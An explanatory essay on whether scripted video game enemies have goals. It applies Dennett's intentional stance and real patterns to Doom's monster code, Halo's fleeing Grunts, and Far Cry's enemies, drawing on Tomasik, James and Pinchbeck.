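# Do Scripted Game Enemies Have Goals? The Intentional Stance and Simple Programs

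## What a goal is and what the intentional stance is

A non-player character is a character in a video game that the program controls and no player does. Many non-player characters are enemies, and the simplest kind of enemy needs hardly more than one rule. In plain pseudocode, where a "frame" is one of the many moments in each second at which the game updates its world, the rule reads:

```
on every frame:
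    if the player is visible:
        shoot at the player
    otherwise:
        wait
```

A player who turns a corner, meets this enemy and loses half their health will say "it wants to kill me", and nobody will find the remark odd. It explains what just happened and is a good guide to what will happen if the player turns the corner again. But the five lines contain no reference to killing or any other result of the shooting. Philosophers of mind ask more generally what must be true of a thing for it to have a goal. Most people can agree that a goal is an outcome at which a system's behaviour is directed, but they disagree about what else is required. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, worked for decades on an answer that starts, as the player does, with trying to predict what the thing will do next.

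### Rules, state machines and policies

The enemy above follows a stimulus-response rule, an instruction that ties a fixed action to a fixed input. Earlier events don't affect what it does, so it waits whether the player ducked behind a crate a second ago or has not come near all day.

To make an enemy's behavior depend more on earlier events, a programmer will usually write a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few listed states and has rules for what to do in each and when to change state. The current state works as a crude memory. Suppose an enemy has three states: waiting, attacking and searching. When it sees the player, it switches from waiting to attacking. When it loses sight of the player, it switches to searching and walks to the spot where the player last stood. If it doesn't find the player within ten seconds of getting there, it goes back to waiting.

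Each program has a policy, which is the complete specification of what a system would do after any sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur. If V is a frame in which the player is visible and N is one in which the player is not, the rule-driven enemy waits after both N, N and V, N, because it responds only to the latest frame. The state machine waits after N, N but searches after V, N, so it has a different policy. Two different programs can also share a policy. One could rewrite the five lines as a state machine with two states, waiting and shooting, without changing what the enemy does in any situation. A policy does not specify how the code produces the behavior. One point on which theories of goals differ is whether having a goal depends on the policy alone or also on the code behind it.

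### Three stances towards a chess computer

In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. "Intentional" in this technical sense has little to do with doing something on purpose. Desires are about things too, so if the enemy has a desire to kill the player, that desire is about the player in a way that a bullet fired at the player is not.

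Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced his idea with a chess-playing computer and an opponent who has to guess its next move. Suppose the opponent has left a knight where the computer can take it, but the computer would lose a rook a few moves later if it did.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. The opponent might predict, for example, that the machine won't move because it is unplugged. In principle, the opponent could also predict the machine's reply by tracing the electricity through it, but there are too many variables for anyone to do this in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, which they can't predict from the other stances.

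Taking the design stance means predicting what a thing will do by assuming it works as its designers intended. Suppose the opponent has a listing of the program, which makes the computer look two moves ahead and take any piece that seems free within those moves. The rook is lost on the third move, which the program doesn't check, so the opponent predicts that the computer will take the knight.

From the intentional stance the opponent treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The prediction is now that the computer will leave the knight alone, because it knows that the capture would lose a rook and does not want to lose one. (The reasoning is that of an example in a later paper, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*.)

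The last prediction is wrong for this program. Dennett allows for that. Someone who predicts from the design stance assumes that nothing will break, and someone who predicts from the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. If the program searched a few moves deeper, the two predictions would agree. Dennett later ranked the stances by authority, physical over design and design over intentional, and added that the more authoritative ones require far more computation. People use the intentional stance because it takes less computation. In 1971, by his account, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, and an opponent did better to ask what a good player would do. The same person can also switch stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning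 it and the physical stance when repairing it.

Game enemies are hard to place in this scheme. The player, who has never seen the code, can rely only on the intentional stance or something close to it, while the programmer can predict every shot by reading the five lines.

### How the prediction works

In the 1981 paper Dennett set out the procedure in four steps.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
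2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and what it is for.
3. Work out, on the same basis, which desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

The intentional stance depends on working out what a system ought to believe and desire. As a rule of thumb, one credits the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room do not normally know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, though they could easily count, because it does not interest them. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light, and that explanation will itself involve mostly true beliefs. For desires, one starts with the basic ones, which in people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds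 desires for whatever the system believes will help it satisfy them. One also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate when its behaviour falls short.

The mouse in Dennett's 1971 paper can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way it will go without having read any studies of mice. Dennett observes that we can infer a creature's beliefs from its behaviour only given its desires, and vice versa. He accepts this circularity and bases the ascriptions on the creature's survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

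A player runs through the same steps in a fraction of a second: "The guard is facing the door and I am standing in the doorway, so it must know that I am here. Guards in this game want intruders dead, so it is going to shoot." The guard shoots, as the player predicted. Only one of the anchors, the regularities, carries over unchanged. A game enemy has no biological needs and no evolutionary history, so what it is "for", in the second step, has to come from the people who made it. This is one reason why arguments about its goals often refer to the designer.

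### What it takes to be an intentional system

An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully and reliably predict by taking the intentional stance. When Dennett called the chess computer an intentional system in 1971, he meant only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict its behaviour. He set aside whether it really had them, and anyone who disliked the word "belief" could call the ascribed items something else and make the same predictions.

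Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett made a much stronger claim, that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system that one can predict in this way, reliably and in quantity. He lists things on which the strategy works at least a little, including people, other mammals, fish, clams, chess computers and thermostats. He also includes apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come.

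Dennett uses the lectern at which he is speaking to test whether the intentional stance excludes anything. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that ascribing this belief and desire gives us no new prediction, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made them up to match. With a mouse or a chess computer, ascribing beliefs and desires lets us predict something that we could not easily have found out otherwise.

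That reply invites a harder objection, since what we could easily have found out depends on how clever we are. An engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs and desires to it. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, suggested imagining Martians who can predict us the same way. They calculate every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing share prices days ahead, without ever supposing that a broker wants anything. If having beliefs depends on who needs the stance, then people have none from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objectively there. They can predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they miss a pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Adopting the stance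 is optional, but how well it would work is a matter of fact. For a game enemy, the matching question is how much of its behavior fits a pattern that "it wants to kill me" captures and no simpler description does.

The definition sets no conditions on internal processes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique reprinted in his collected papers, illustrates this with Dennett's own example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as one likes. Sally gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs but computes them by a quite different method. The three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance, so anyone who credits Mary with a desire must credit both robots with it. In the terms used above, Ruth and Sally share a policy, and only the policy matters under the definition. Stich takes this for instrumentalism,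 the view that beliefs and desires are useful devices for calculation but not real things, and he can cite passages in which Dennett calls them "idealized fictions".

Others try to keep the stance but deny that its success is enough to make something a true believer. beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, describes nickel spheres on the surface of water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assemble into snake-like chains, and a chain that has picked up a plastic bead as a head swims around and snatches loose spheres, growing and speeding up. Onlookers can hardly avoid saying that it hunts, though physicists can explain its behavior with known laws. He concludes that every true believer is an intentional system but some intentional systems are not true believers, so a true believer must meet a further condition. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's 1981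 statement, which makes a further condition unnecessary. But it finds some support in the same paper, where Dennett concedes that the stance sometimes works for the wrong reasons, as when an electrician explains that lightning always wants the best way to ground.

### Real patterns

If beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, it matters whether those patterns are really there. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explored this question using rectangles of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form thick vertical bars. He printed six versions with different amounts of random error. The bars are obvious in the cleanest version, but the noisiest has so many errors that its dots look random.

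To send such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, whatever it shows. A shorter way is to send the rule ("ten black, ten white, and so on") and a list of the exceptions. Suppose that nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to number any dot from 1 to 900, so the list costs 90 bits, and the rule adds a little more. As the errors multiply the saving shrinks. With a quarter of the dots wrong, a plain list would be longer than the picture, but the most economical code for the exceptions still gets by with about

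900 × (−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾) ≈ 730 bits.

If half the dots are wrong at random, no description is more efficient than copying every dot. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description shorter than the series itself can capture it.

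Dennett moves from dots to the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three goes on or stays on, and all other cells go off. These rules are the entire physics of the grid, and anyone who applies them can predict the next state without error. Observers soon start to speak of "gliders", groups of five cells that travel diagonally, and of "eaters" that consume gliders. One could in principle use such parts to build a general-purpose computer, on the order of ten trillion cells in size, and have it play chess. A person who knew what the array was could then predict its behaviour by thinking for a moment about White's best move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction could be wrong, as the chess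 program may be poor or stray debris may wreck the machine, but by Dennett's criterion the chess player is a real pattern in the cells.

Like Life, a video game has its own small physics that somebody wrote. In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik uses roughly this understanding to sort enemies by the stance that suits them. The Goombas of *Super Mario Bros.* walk in one direction until they hit an obstacle, then turn around. We can predict them as we would a bouncing ball, and he assigns them to the physical stance. The Hammer Bros. in the same game turn to face Mario and chase him if he takes too long, which in Tomasik's view puts them closer to the intentional stance. The sorting is informal and involves no measurement, but it shows that the question of pattern can have different answers for two enemies in the same game.

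Dennett called his position on the reality of goals a mild realism, and contrasted it with Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett would not require a game enemy's goal to be written somewhere in the program, as Fodor's view would. He also accepts that two observers may describe the same person by different sets of beliefs and desires, each tolerating some errors as noise, and that both may predict well over the long run while disagreeing about particular acts, even about whether she will kill herself. Many will find this hard to accept, but he says that there are then two real patterns and no deeper fact that makes one of them the true account. He declined to say whether the result was realism or instrumentalism. Millhouse (2021) thinks the degree of realism unclear and proposes a stricter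 test, on which a system properly instantiates a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in it. That test would at least count against interpretations as contrived as the lectern's.

### Whose goal it is

The "it" in "it wants to kill me" can refer to more than one thing. One is the fictional character, such as a demon that hates all humans. The game's story determines what the demon wants, much as a novel determines what its hero wants. The demon in the story would still want the same thing if the programmers deleted the enemy's code and left a motionless demon in the corridor.

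It can also be the program that drives the character. The program is real and runs on a real machine, but it contains no gun or blood. It represents the player's body as a set of coordinates, and it determines whether the player is "visible" by checking whether a line between two points crosses a wall. Tomasik warns against dismissing the program along with the fictional demon. He argues that transistors are as real as neurons, and that the walls of a game's dungeon constrain what the program can do even though there are no physical walls inside the computer. Programmers mix talk of the character with talk of the program. The functions he lists from the source code of *Doom 3* include FaceEnemy and MoveToAttackPosition. Those names describe the character, but the machine would carry out the same instructions if the functions were called something else.

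The designer has goals in the everyday sense, and they may differ from the demon's. A designer generally wants the player to have a good time, which may mean a narrow escape, and a designer who worsens the demon's aim to allow one is working against the demon. So "wants the player dead" may be true of the character and false of the designer, which leaves open whether it is true of the program. It may be hard to avoid referring to the designer's goals even when nobody is talking about wants. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) distinguish two readings of Dennett's design stance, and on one of them, anyone who predicts an artefact's behaviour from its design is already taking the intentional stance towards its designer.

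There are four main answers to whether the program itself has a goal. The first is that the rule is not a goal, because it ties an action to an input without reference to any outcome. The philosopher Bennett gives a reason for this view in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, where he looks for goals when an animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different inputs, that no mechanical description would group together. The second is that the rule is a goal in a minimal degree. Tomasik takes this view of much game behaviour, because he holds that game characters differ from animals in complexity and not in kind. The third is that it is an as-if goal, which the player ascribes as a manner of speaking, without claiming that the program really has one. The fourth is that it is a derived goal, which the program has only because its makers or users gave it that purpose, so the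 goal is strictly the designer's.

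## The Doom monster and the rule "see player, shoot player"

The monsters in *Doom*, a shooter that id Software published in 1993, seem to follow the five-line rule. The zombieman, a dead soldier with a gun, stands about until the player walks in and then opens fire. Anyone can look up what it really does, because id Software later released the game's source code. According to a note with the first release, reproduced in osgcc's *DOOM*, the code ran only on Linux, so it may differ in places from the program sold in 1993. id Software put the code under a free licence in 1999 (*Doom source code, under the GNU GPL*). Most of what the monsters do is in *p_enemy.c*, a file of about 2,000 lines that the Linux distribution Debian keeps in its archive.

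### How a monster notices the player

A Doom monster is a state machine. A walkthrough on Game Developer, a trade website, covers its main states, including idling, chasing, attacking at close range, attacking from a distance, flinching and dying. The game updates its world 35 times a second, in steps called tics. Each state lasts for a set number of tics, can run one function, and specifies the next state.

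While a monster idles, the game repeatedly runs a function called A_Look on it, which first checks for noise. When the player fires a gun, the game marks the player as a "sound target" in that part of the map and spreads the mark to connected parts until closed doors or special sound-blocking lines stop it. A monster standing in a marked part goes after the player at once, even if it can't see them. Monsters that the level designer has set to lie in ambush are the exception, because they also need a clear view of the player.

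If there is no mark, A_Look searches for a living player in the monster's line of sight, at any distance. To save time, the game first checks a precomputed table of which parts of the map have no line of sight between them. A_Look also ignores a player in the half-circle behind the monster unless the player is within 64 units, slightly more than a zombieman's height, so a player can creep up from behind only to that distance. Doom Wiki's *Melee attack* gives the 64-unit value for the constant that sets this limit. Once A_Look has found a player, it stores that player as the monster's target, plays the monster's cry and switches the monster to chasing.

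The programmers' comments in the Debian copy sometimes credit monsters with mental abilities that the code doesn't give them. According to a comment above the noise function, a monster yelling at a player will alert other monsters. But A_Look only plays the yell as a sound effect and never calls the noise function, so the yell alerts nobody. The game also records a gunshot on the monster's part of the map, not in the monster's own memory. That record stays there, so a monster that later goes back to idling in the same place will set off after the player again without hearing anything new.

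### The chase

A function called A_Chase moves the monster towards its target. Doom Wiki's *A_Chase* lists all eight frames of the zombieman's running animation as calling the function. ModDB's *Doom Source Code tutorial 8*, a guide for hobbyists who modify the game, shows one of those frames lasting four tics. At that rate, A_Chase runs about nine times a second.

Monsters walk only in the eight compass directions. To choose one, the code goes through the following steps in order and takes the first direction in which the monster can move.

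1. Compare the monster's coordinates with the target's. A difference of more than 10 units gives east or west on one axis, and north or south on the other.
2. If both axes give a direction, try the diagonal between them.
3. Try the two directions separately, usually starting with the axis on which the target is farther away.
4. Try the direction in which the monster was already walking.
5. Try every direction in turn, clockwise or anticlockwise.
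6. Turn back the way the monster came. The earlier steps all leave this direction out.

The monster keeps to the chosen direction for up to 16 steps, or until something blocks it, and then the code chooses again. Unlike the pathfinding in many later games, this code never works out a route. If a door is in the way, the monster opens it. Debian's *p_map.c*, the file that handles movement, stops monsters from climbing a step of more than 24 units, and stops those that can't fly from walking off a drop of more than 24 units. It also lets level designers draw invisible lines that block monsters but not players, so a monster may halt in the middle of an open floor for no reason a player can see.

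In the first step, the code reads the target's coordinates without checking whether the monster can see the target, so a monster on the far side of a wall still heads for the player's current position. This makes it harder to fool than the simple searching enemy described earlier, which walks to the spot where the player last stood.

### The attack and the list of numbers

Before each step, A_Chase tests whether the monster should attack. A monster with claws or teeth strikes if the target is in sight and within 44 units plus the target's radius. To fire a gun or throw a fireball, a monster must also have the target in sight. On every difficulty setting except the hardest, it must have finished its current walk, and it can't attack twice in a row. A zombieman that has just woken normally holds its fire for another eight calls to A_Chase, slightly under a second.

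If it meets these conditions, a number decides. The code calculates

d = distance to the target − 64,

subtracts another 128 if the monster has no close attack, and cuts the result to 200 if it is larger. (A few monsters have their own adjustments.) It then draws a number from 0 to 255, and the monster holds its fire if the number is smaller than d. A zombieman has no close attack, so it always passes at 192 units or less. At 292 units d is 100, and from 392 units onwards it is 200.

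The numbers come from a fixed list of 256, given in full in Debian's *m_random.c* and beginning 0, 8, 109, 220, 222. Each draw takes the next number in the list, returning to the first after the last. Of these numbers, 154 are at least 100 and 53 are at least 200, so the zombieman passes about three times in five at 292 units and about one time in five at long range. Doom Wiki's *Pseudorandom number generator* explains that the simulation of play keeps a single position in the list, so whether a zombieman fires can depend on how many numbers the other monsters have just used. If the game restarted from the same position and the player repeated exactly the same actions, every monster would repeat its actions too. The monsters' apparent whims follow a fixed policy, and one of its inputs is a list position that players cannot see.

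According to ModDB, the zombieman's attack has three states. It faces the target for 10 tics, fires and holds for 8, then recovers for 8 before resuming the chase. The shot can go about 22 degrees wide, and a hit removes 3 to 15 points of health. The code never checks during this sequence whether the shot hit or whether the target is still alive and in view, so if the player steps behind a pillar while the zombieman is aiming, it shoots the pillar. Another soldier, the heavy weapon dude, fires in bursts and usually stops soon after its target dies or disappears from sight, because its code repeatedly checks for both during the burst.

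In the same plain pseudocode as before, the rule for a monster that has noticed the player is roughly:

```
if the target is dead or missing:
    look for another player, and if there is none, idle
otherwise, if the target is in sight and close enough to bite:
    bite
otherwise, if the target is in sight, the last walk is over
        and the next number on the list is high enough:
    aim, fire and resume the chase
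otherwise:
    take a step, changing direction if the way is blocked
        or the last walk is over
```

A monster that can't bite skips the second branch, and a monster with nothing to fire or throw skips the third.

### The target's death and fights between monsters

When a player or a monster dies, Debian's *p_inter.c*, the file that handles damage, removes the flag that makes the body shootable. If the flag is gone at the next call of A_Chase, the function searches in all directions for another living player. If there is none, the monster goes back to idling where it is. The game counts the player's kills but not the monsters'. This behavior fits the ascription of a desire to kill the player well enough, since someone with that desire would also stop once the player was dead, but A_Chase runs the same branch when the dead target is another monster and when the monster has no target.

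The damage code can make one monster target another. Whenever a monster is hurt, the code looks up which creature was responsible. If a countdown in the injured monster has reached zero, that creature becomes its new target and the countdown restarts, which keeps the monster from switching repeatedly between attackers. The code doesn't check whose side the attacker is on or whom it was aiming at. If two zombiemen are chasing the player and one gets shot by walking into the other's line of fire, it turns and starts shooting at its ally. The ally turns too when a bullet hits it. Players can cause this deliberately by luring one monster in front of another.

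The code for projectiles limits these fights. A fireball that hits a monster of the thrower's own kind explodes but does no damage, so an imp's fireball never provokes another imp. Two of the larger demons, the Hell knight and the baron of Hell, count as the same kind. Bullets and explosions can still hurt monsters of the same kind, according to ZDoom Wiki's *Infight*, which documents a later version of the game's engine. The damage code also prevents other monsters from targeting the arch-vile, a demon that raises dead monsters, even when it burns them.

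In the code for injuries, a flag lets an injured monster shoot at the next opportunity without drawing a random number. The comment beside it is "fight back!", but the flag doesn't record who caused the injury. If an ally's bullet hits a monster whose countdown is still running, the monster keeps the player as its target and shoots at the player, who didn't injure it.

### Four situations

A player predicts all this from the single assumption that the monster wants him dead and believes he is there. The table below compares the predictions from this assumption with what the code does. The monster in the third row is the pink creature that the game calls a demon, whose only attack is a bite.

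| Situation | What the ascription predicts | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | The monster closes in and attacks until the player is dead. | The monster walks towards the player in one of eight directions and fires between walks when the list allows it. It stops when the player is dead. |
| A wall between them | The monster goes to where it last saw the player, or waits where he must come out. | The monster steers by the player's present coordinates. Where the wall stops it, it takes the first free direction. |
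| The player in plain view on a high ledge | The demon looks for a way up, or gets out of the player's line of fire. | The demon keeps walking up to the ledge and away again. It bites if the player is close enough on the flat map. |
| A stray shot from an ally | The monster ignores the accident and stays after the player. | If the shot hurts the monster and its countdown is at zero, it attacks the ally instead. |

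On open ground, ascribing a goal to the zombieman and reading its scripted rule lead to the same predictions about everything that matters to a player. We can't use the goal to predict the exact tic on which the zombieman will fire, but a player doesn't need to know that, and we can predict the rest correctly with almost no effort. There would be little reason to object to the ascription if the game had no walls, ledges or crossfire.

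The wall makes it hard to ascribe the belief, but not the desire. Under Dennett's rule of thumb, we credit a system with the truths its experience has made available, and a monster that can't see the player has no experience of where the player has gone since. We can't fix this by saying that monsters always know where the player is, because one belief about the player's location can't explain both their walking and their shooting. When an item makes the player partly invisible, a monster's aim goes wrong by up to 45 degrees, but it chooses its walking direction as accurately as before. The game adds this error in the function that turns a monster to shoot, but not in the one that picks its walking direction.

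The ledge raises a different problem, because the test for a close attack measures only horizontal distance. A player near the edge can seem out of reach of a demon far below and still be bitten. If the player stands farther back, the demon can't bite and keeps shuffling around below while the player shoots it. It will climb a staircase if it happens to walk onto one, but the code has no routine for finding stairs or getting out of the line of fire. Dennett allows us to lower our estimate of a system's rationality when its behaviour falls short, so we could call the demon stupid. That would explain the shuffling, but it wouldn't lead anyone to expect the bite.

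When one monster's shot hits another, the ascribed desire wrongly predicts what the injured monster will do. We can easily add a second desire, such as revenge, and players tend to read these fights as grudges. Unlike the lectern's desire to stay where it is, a desire for revenge yields new predictions that a player can use. But each exception in the code then requires another addition. We would have to say that monsters respect the arch-vile too much to hit back, and that a monster with its countdown running is too angry with the player to notice anyone else.

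A plainer description covers all four situations. The monster walks towards its current target, attacks when it passes a few tests of distance and sight, and changes targets when another creature hurts it. This is the design stance without the programming terms, and it is hardly longer than ascribing a belief and a desire. Nozick's Martians had to do an enormous amount of calculation to avoid talking about what brokers want, whereas a player can learn in an afternoon to describe Doom monsters without such talk. The Doom monster is therefore a weak case for the claim that "it wants to kill me" captures a pattern that no simpler description does.

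Someone who thinks the monster has a goal could reply that the plainer description still contains the word "target". Desires are about things, and the code similarly stores, for each monster, a pointer to a particular creature that directs its walking and shooting. But storing a target isn't enough for a desire, because the same slot has other uses. In a fireball, the "target" slot holds the monster that threw it, so that the game can attribute the damage to that monster. When an arch-vile finds a body to raise, the code briefly stores the body as its target, runs the function that turns a monster to face its target, and then restores the old one. Neither use suggests a desire to attack whatever is in the slot. The slot seems to hold the object of a desire because A_Chase uses it to move the monster nearer and attack.

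### James's wall

The psychologist and philosopher William James proposed a test for cases like this in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet much as Romeo hurries towards Juliet. If someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings press against the card and never go around its edge. If someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach Juliet. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as much as he has to, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way.

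Suppose the player stands due east of a zombieman, behind a long north-south wall. The code tries east, but the wall blocks it. In the fifth step the code tries the other directions, and a random number determines whether the zombieman goes north or south along the wall. If it goes north, the player is to the south-east when that walk ends. The wall blocks south-east and east, and the code leaves south until last because it would be a complete reversal, so the zombieman keeps going north. This repeats until the zombieman reaches the end of the wall, where it can move east and come round the other side.

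The zombieman does better than the filings, but its code contains nothing about getting around walls. It follows this wall because the code tries some directions before others. An alcove is harder when its closed end lies between the monster and the player. The only way out then leads away from the player, and the monster may return to the closed end several times before it happens to walk out, whereas Romeo would see the opening and leave.

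James also gave the example of a frog under water that needs to breathe. If someone lowers an upturned jar over it, the frog explores restlessly until it finds its way down and out under the rim, whereas air bubbles would stay pressed against the glass. James grouped the frog with Romeo. The monster's wandering looks much like the frog's, and anyone who accepts the frog's behavior as evidence of an end will find it hard to deny that the monster has one based only on how it behaves at the wall.

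But the wall tests only for the goal of reaching the player, whereas the goal ascribed to the monster was killing the player. The same walking code would suit a monster that wanted to reach the player without harming them. To test for the goal of killing, we need an obstacle to the player's death, such as the item in the game that makes the player invulnerable for a while. While it lasts, the damage code in the Debian archive ignores every ordinary hit. A_Chase doesn't check for the item, and the monsters keep biting and shooting at the same rate, although their attacks have no effect and they could back off until the item wears off. Like the filings against the card, they don't change their behavior to get around the obstacle.

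Tomasik doubts that success should count for so much. He admits that the Hammer Bros. are not clever at getting round obstacles, but points out that a person can long to see someone who has died, or to discover the final theory of physics without being able to follow first-grade mathematics. This is a fair objection to anyone who would deny a goal to every creature that fails. James's test, however, is whether behaviour changes when the usual means fail. A person with a hopeless wish can also show it in many other ways, such as by talking about it, whereas the only evidence of a goal in a zombieman is its chasing and shooting.

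### Which stance suits which character

The simplest characters Tomasik classifies come from *Squirrel Eat Squirrel*, a 396-line teaching example. Squirrels of various sizes wander across the screen, occasionally changing direction at random. If one touches the player's squirrel, the bigger one wins. The squirrels don't turn towards the player, avoid danger or plan a route. Tomasik compares them to planets, which absorb asteroids but break apart when they hit something larger. He puts them under the physical stance with the Goombas, and observes that a real bouncing ball is arguably more complicated than a Goomba because its motion involves acceleration and friction. We can credit the Hammer Bros., which turn and chase Mario, with a belief about where he is and the goal of hitting him with their hammers.

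Doom's monsters also turn towards the player and give chase, so by this standard they belong with the Hammer Bros. But this classification leaves out the design stance, which worked best for the zombieman and may suit the Goombas too. Taking the physical stance towards a Goomba would strictly mean tracing the electricity through the console, and someone who predicts that it will turn round at the next pipe is relying on a rule that a programmer gave it. Placing Goombas under the physical stance is fair only if we treat the rules of the game's world as its physics. Tomasik does not think the boundaries between the stances are clear, and he also suggests settling such cases by comparing the lengths of the rival descriptions.

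He distinguishes two kinds of program by where a goal would be found. A planner, such as the one behind the soldiers of *F.E.A.R.*, contains an explicit description of what it should bring about, while a state machine does not, and an observer has to infer its goals from its behaviour. He regards a state machine as a tidy way to organise many stimulus-response rules, and warns against reading more into the code than is there because programmers give the states human-sounding names.

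The monster code supports him. Several functions test whether a creature's health has fallen to zero, but these tests only make a monster stop attacking, skip a dead player when it looks for a target, or allow it to change targets. No function compares the available actions by how likely they are to kill the player. We therefore have to infer any goal of killing the player, and what we infer depends on what we have watched. Someone who has only seen monsters on open ground will infer that they want the player dead. Someone who has watched two zombiemen shoot each other will infer a grudge, and someone who has seen monsters fire at an invulnerable player may decide that they just like shooting. The code determines which observer will predict the next case correctly, but it doesn't contain any of the three goals.

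Tomasik argues that if game characters differ from animals only in complexity, and we care a lot about animals, then we may have reason to care a tiny bit about the characters, especially the more elaborate ones. He ranks today's characters well below insects and perhaps level with plants. He adds that fitting the intentional stance does not obviously make a thing matter morally. The stance also fits search engines, corporations and the software that shares out work among servers, so anyone who counts it as morally relevant should be ready to include those. He has repeatedly met the objection that these characters feel nothing because they have no sophisticated way of monitoring their own states. He grants that this is relevant and might on reflection persuade him, but he questions whether self-monitoring is the only part of an emotion that counts, since psychologists also list appraising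 events and preparing a response. A Doom monster does a little of each, because an injury lowers its health, can interrupt its attack and may give it a new target. Its cry of pain involves much less, as the function that produces it, A_Pain, checks whether the monster has a pain sound and plays it.

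## Halo's Grunts and why players see goals in simple rules

A Doom monster cries out when it wakes and flinches when a shot hurts it, but otherwise gives few outward signs of what its code is doing. Bungie, the studio that made the 2001 shooter *Halo*, wanted players to be able to see why an enemy acted as it did. The game's enemies belong to the Covenant, an alliance of alien species in which aggressive Elites lead small, cowardly Grunts. The Grunts run away when an Elite dies.

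### What the play tests found

In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 talk to other game developers, Butcher and Griesemer described how Halo's enemies work. Each enemy has its own record of what it has perceived, chiefly by sight, hearing and touch. Each species has its own rules for responding to events such as gunfire, an injury or a death. Grunts flee easily, while injured Elites seek cover. Because an enemy acts on its own record, the player can fool it. This makes it more useful to ascribe beliefs to a Halo enemy than to a Doom monster, which steers by the player's true coordinates even through a wall.

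Bungie tested the game on groups of 25 to 35 people who had never played it, having them play for an hour and then fill out a survey. At first nobody noticed that the Grunts ran away when an Elite died, so the developers kept adding clues. According to their account, quoted in *Trigens Can't Swim* (Pinchbeck, 2008), every Grunt in the finished game runs every time an Elite dies, waving its hands above its head and screaming, and half the time one of them shouts "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The developers still estimated that less than a third of players connected the Grunts' running away with the Elite's death.

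That figure is a guess by people who had watched a lot of testing, and it concerns only whether players connected the Grunts' flight with the Elite's death. Someone can see a screaming Grunt run past and conclude that it is afraid without working out that the Elite's death set it off. Players may have remembered the panic better than its cause. Damian Isla, who was responsible for the AI in *Halo 2* and *Halo 3*, later called the Grunts' flight the most memorable interaction between the two species, according to *Game Developer*.

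Early versions of the enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising an opponent, which gave players a chance to surprise them or back off. Testers mistook the pause for a bug and said it made the enemies look dumb, so Bungie removed it.

Making enemies tougher seems to have made them look more intelligent. In a test with weak enemies, 8% of players rated them very intelligent and 20% not intelligent. With tough enemies, the figures were 43% and 0%. The groups were small, so 8% is probably two or three people, and Butcher and Griesemer don't say whether anything else changed between the tests. If toughness was the main difference, the ratings depended more on how long the enemies survived to show their decisions than on how they made them. The two developers opened *The Illusion of Intelligence* by saying that they didn't know how to make enemies intelligent and could only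 explain how to make them appear so.

### Pinchbeck's cheap signs

Pinchbeck, a games researcher, builds a general argument on cases like this. He looks at the intentionality that players read into a character, rather than the intentionality that a programmer may put into a computer, which Dennett had written about in 1969. He argues that a designer can get players to take the intentional stance with a few signs that take almost no work to program, and that these signs often matter more than sophisticated code. One of his examples is the rage that players see when Doom's monsters turn on each other. In another, an enemy that loses 10 or more points of health starts moving faster and shooting more often but less accurately. The programmer only has to change a few numbers already in the program, and players will see rage or panic.

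A programmer can sometimes make an enemy look cleverer by leaving code out. The Steelheads in *Resistance: Fall of Man* carry rifles that shoot through walls. They turn towards the player's position whatever is in between, which is easier to program than aiming along a clear line of sight. Players get the impression that the Steelheads know where they are hiding and want to flush them out.

Pinchbeck's main examples come from *Far Cry* (2004), a shooter whose enemies include human mercenaries and Trigens, which the story presents as genetically engineered apes. Trigens drown even in fairly shallow water and usually avoid it. Few players have seen a gorilla swim, so they readily conclude that Trigens are afraid of water.

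The mercenaries can swim, like people, but they tend to stay in the water once they are in it. A player can lure in a group of eight to ten with a few shots or thrown rocks, and they will tread water indefinitely, shouting abuse at an opponent they can't see. They can't use their weapons while swimming, and they don't leave even when the player shoots at them. Pinchbeck argues that two behaviours conflict, because the mercenaries have switched to combat but made themselves defenceless, and they do nothing to solve the problem. No sane person would do this, so players can no longer see them as people who want to win a fight.

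If the player watches the mercenaries through binoculars from a safe distance, the game may play a recording in which two of them grumble about the climate and one says he hates bugs. Pinchbeck points out that the recording gives them opinions, a relationship and a past, although it involves no intelligence and players can finish the game without hearing it.

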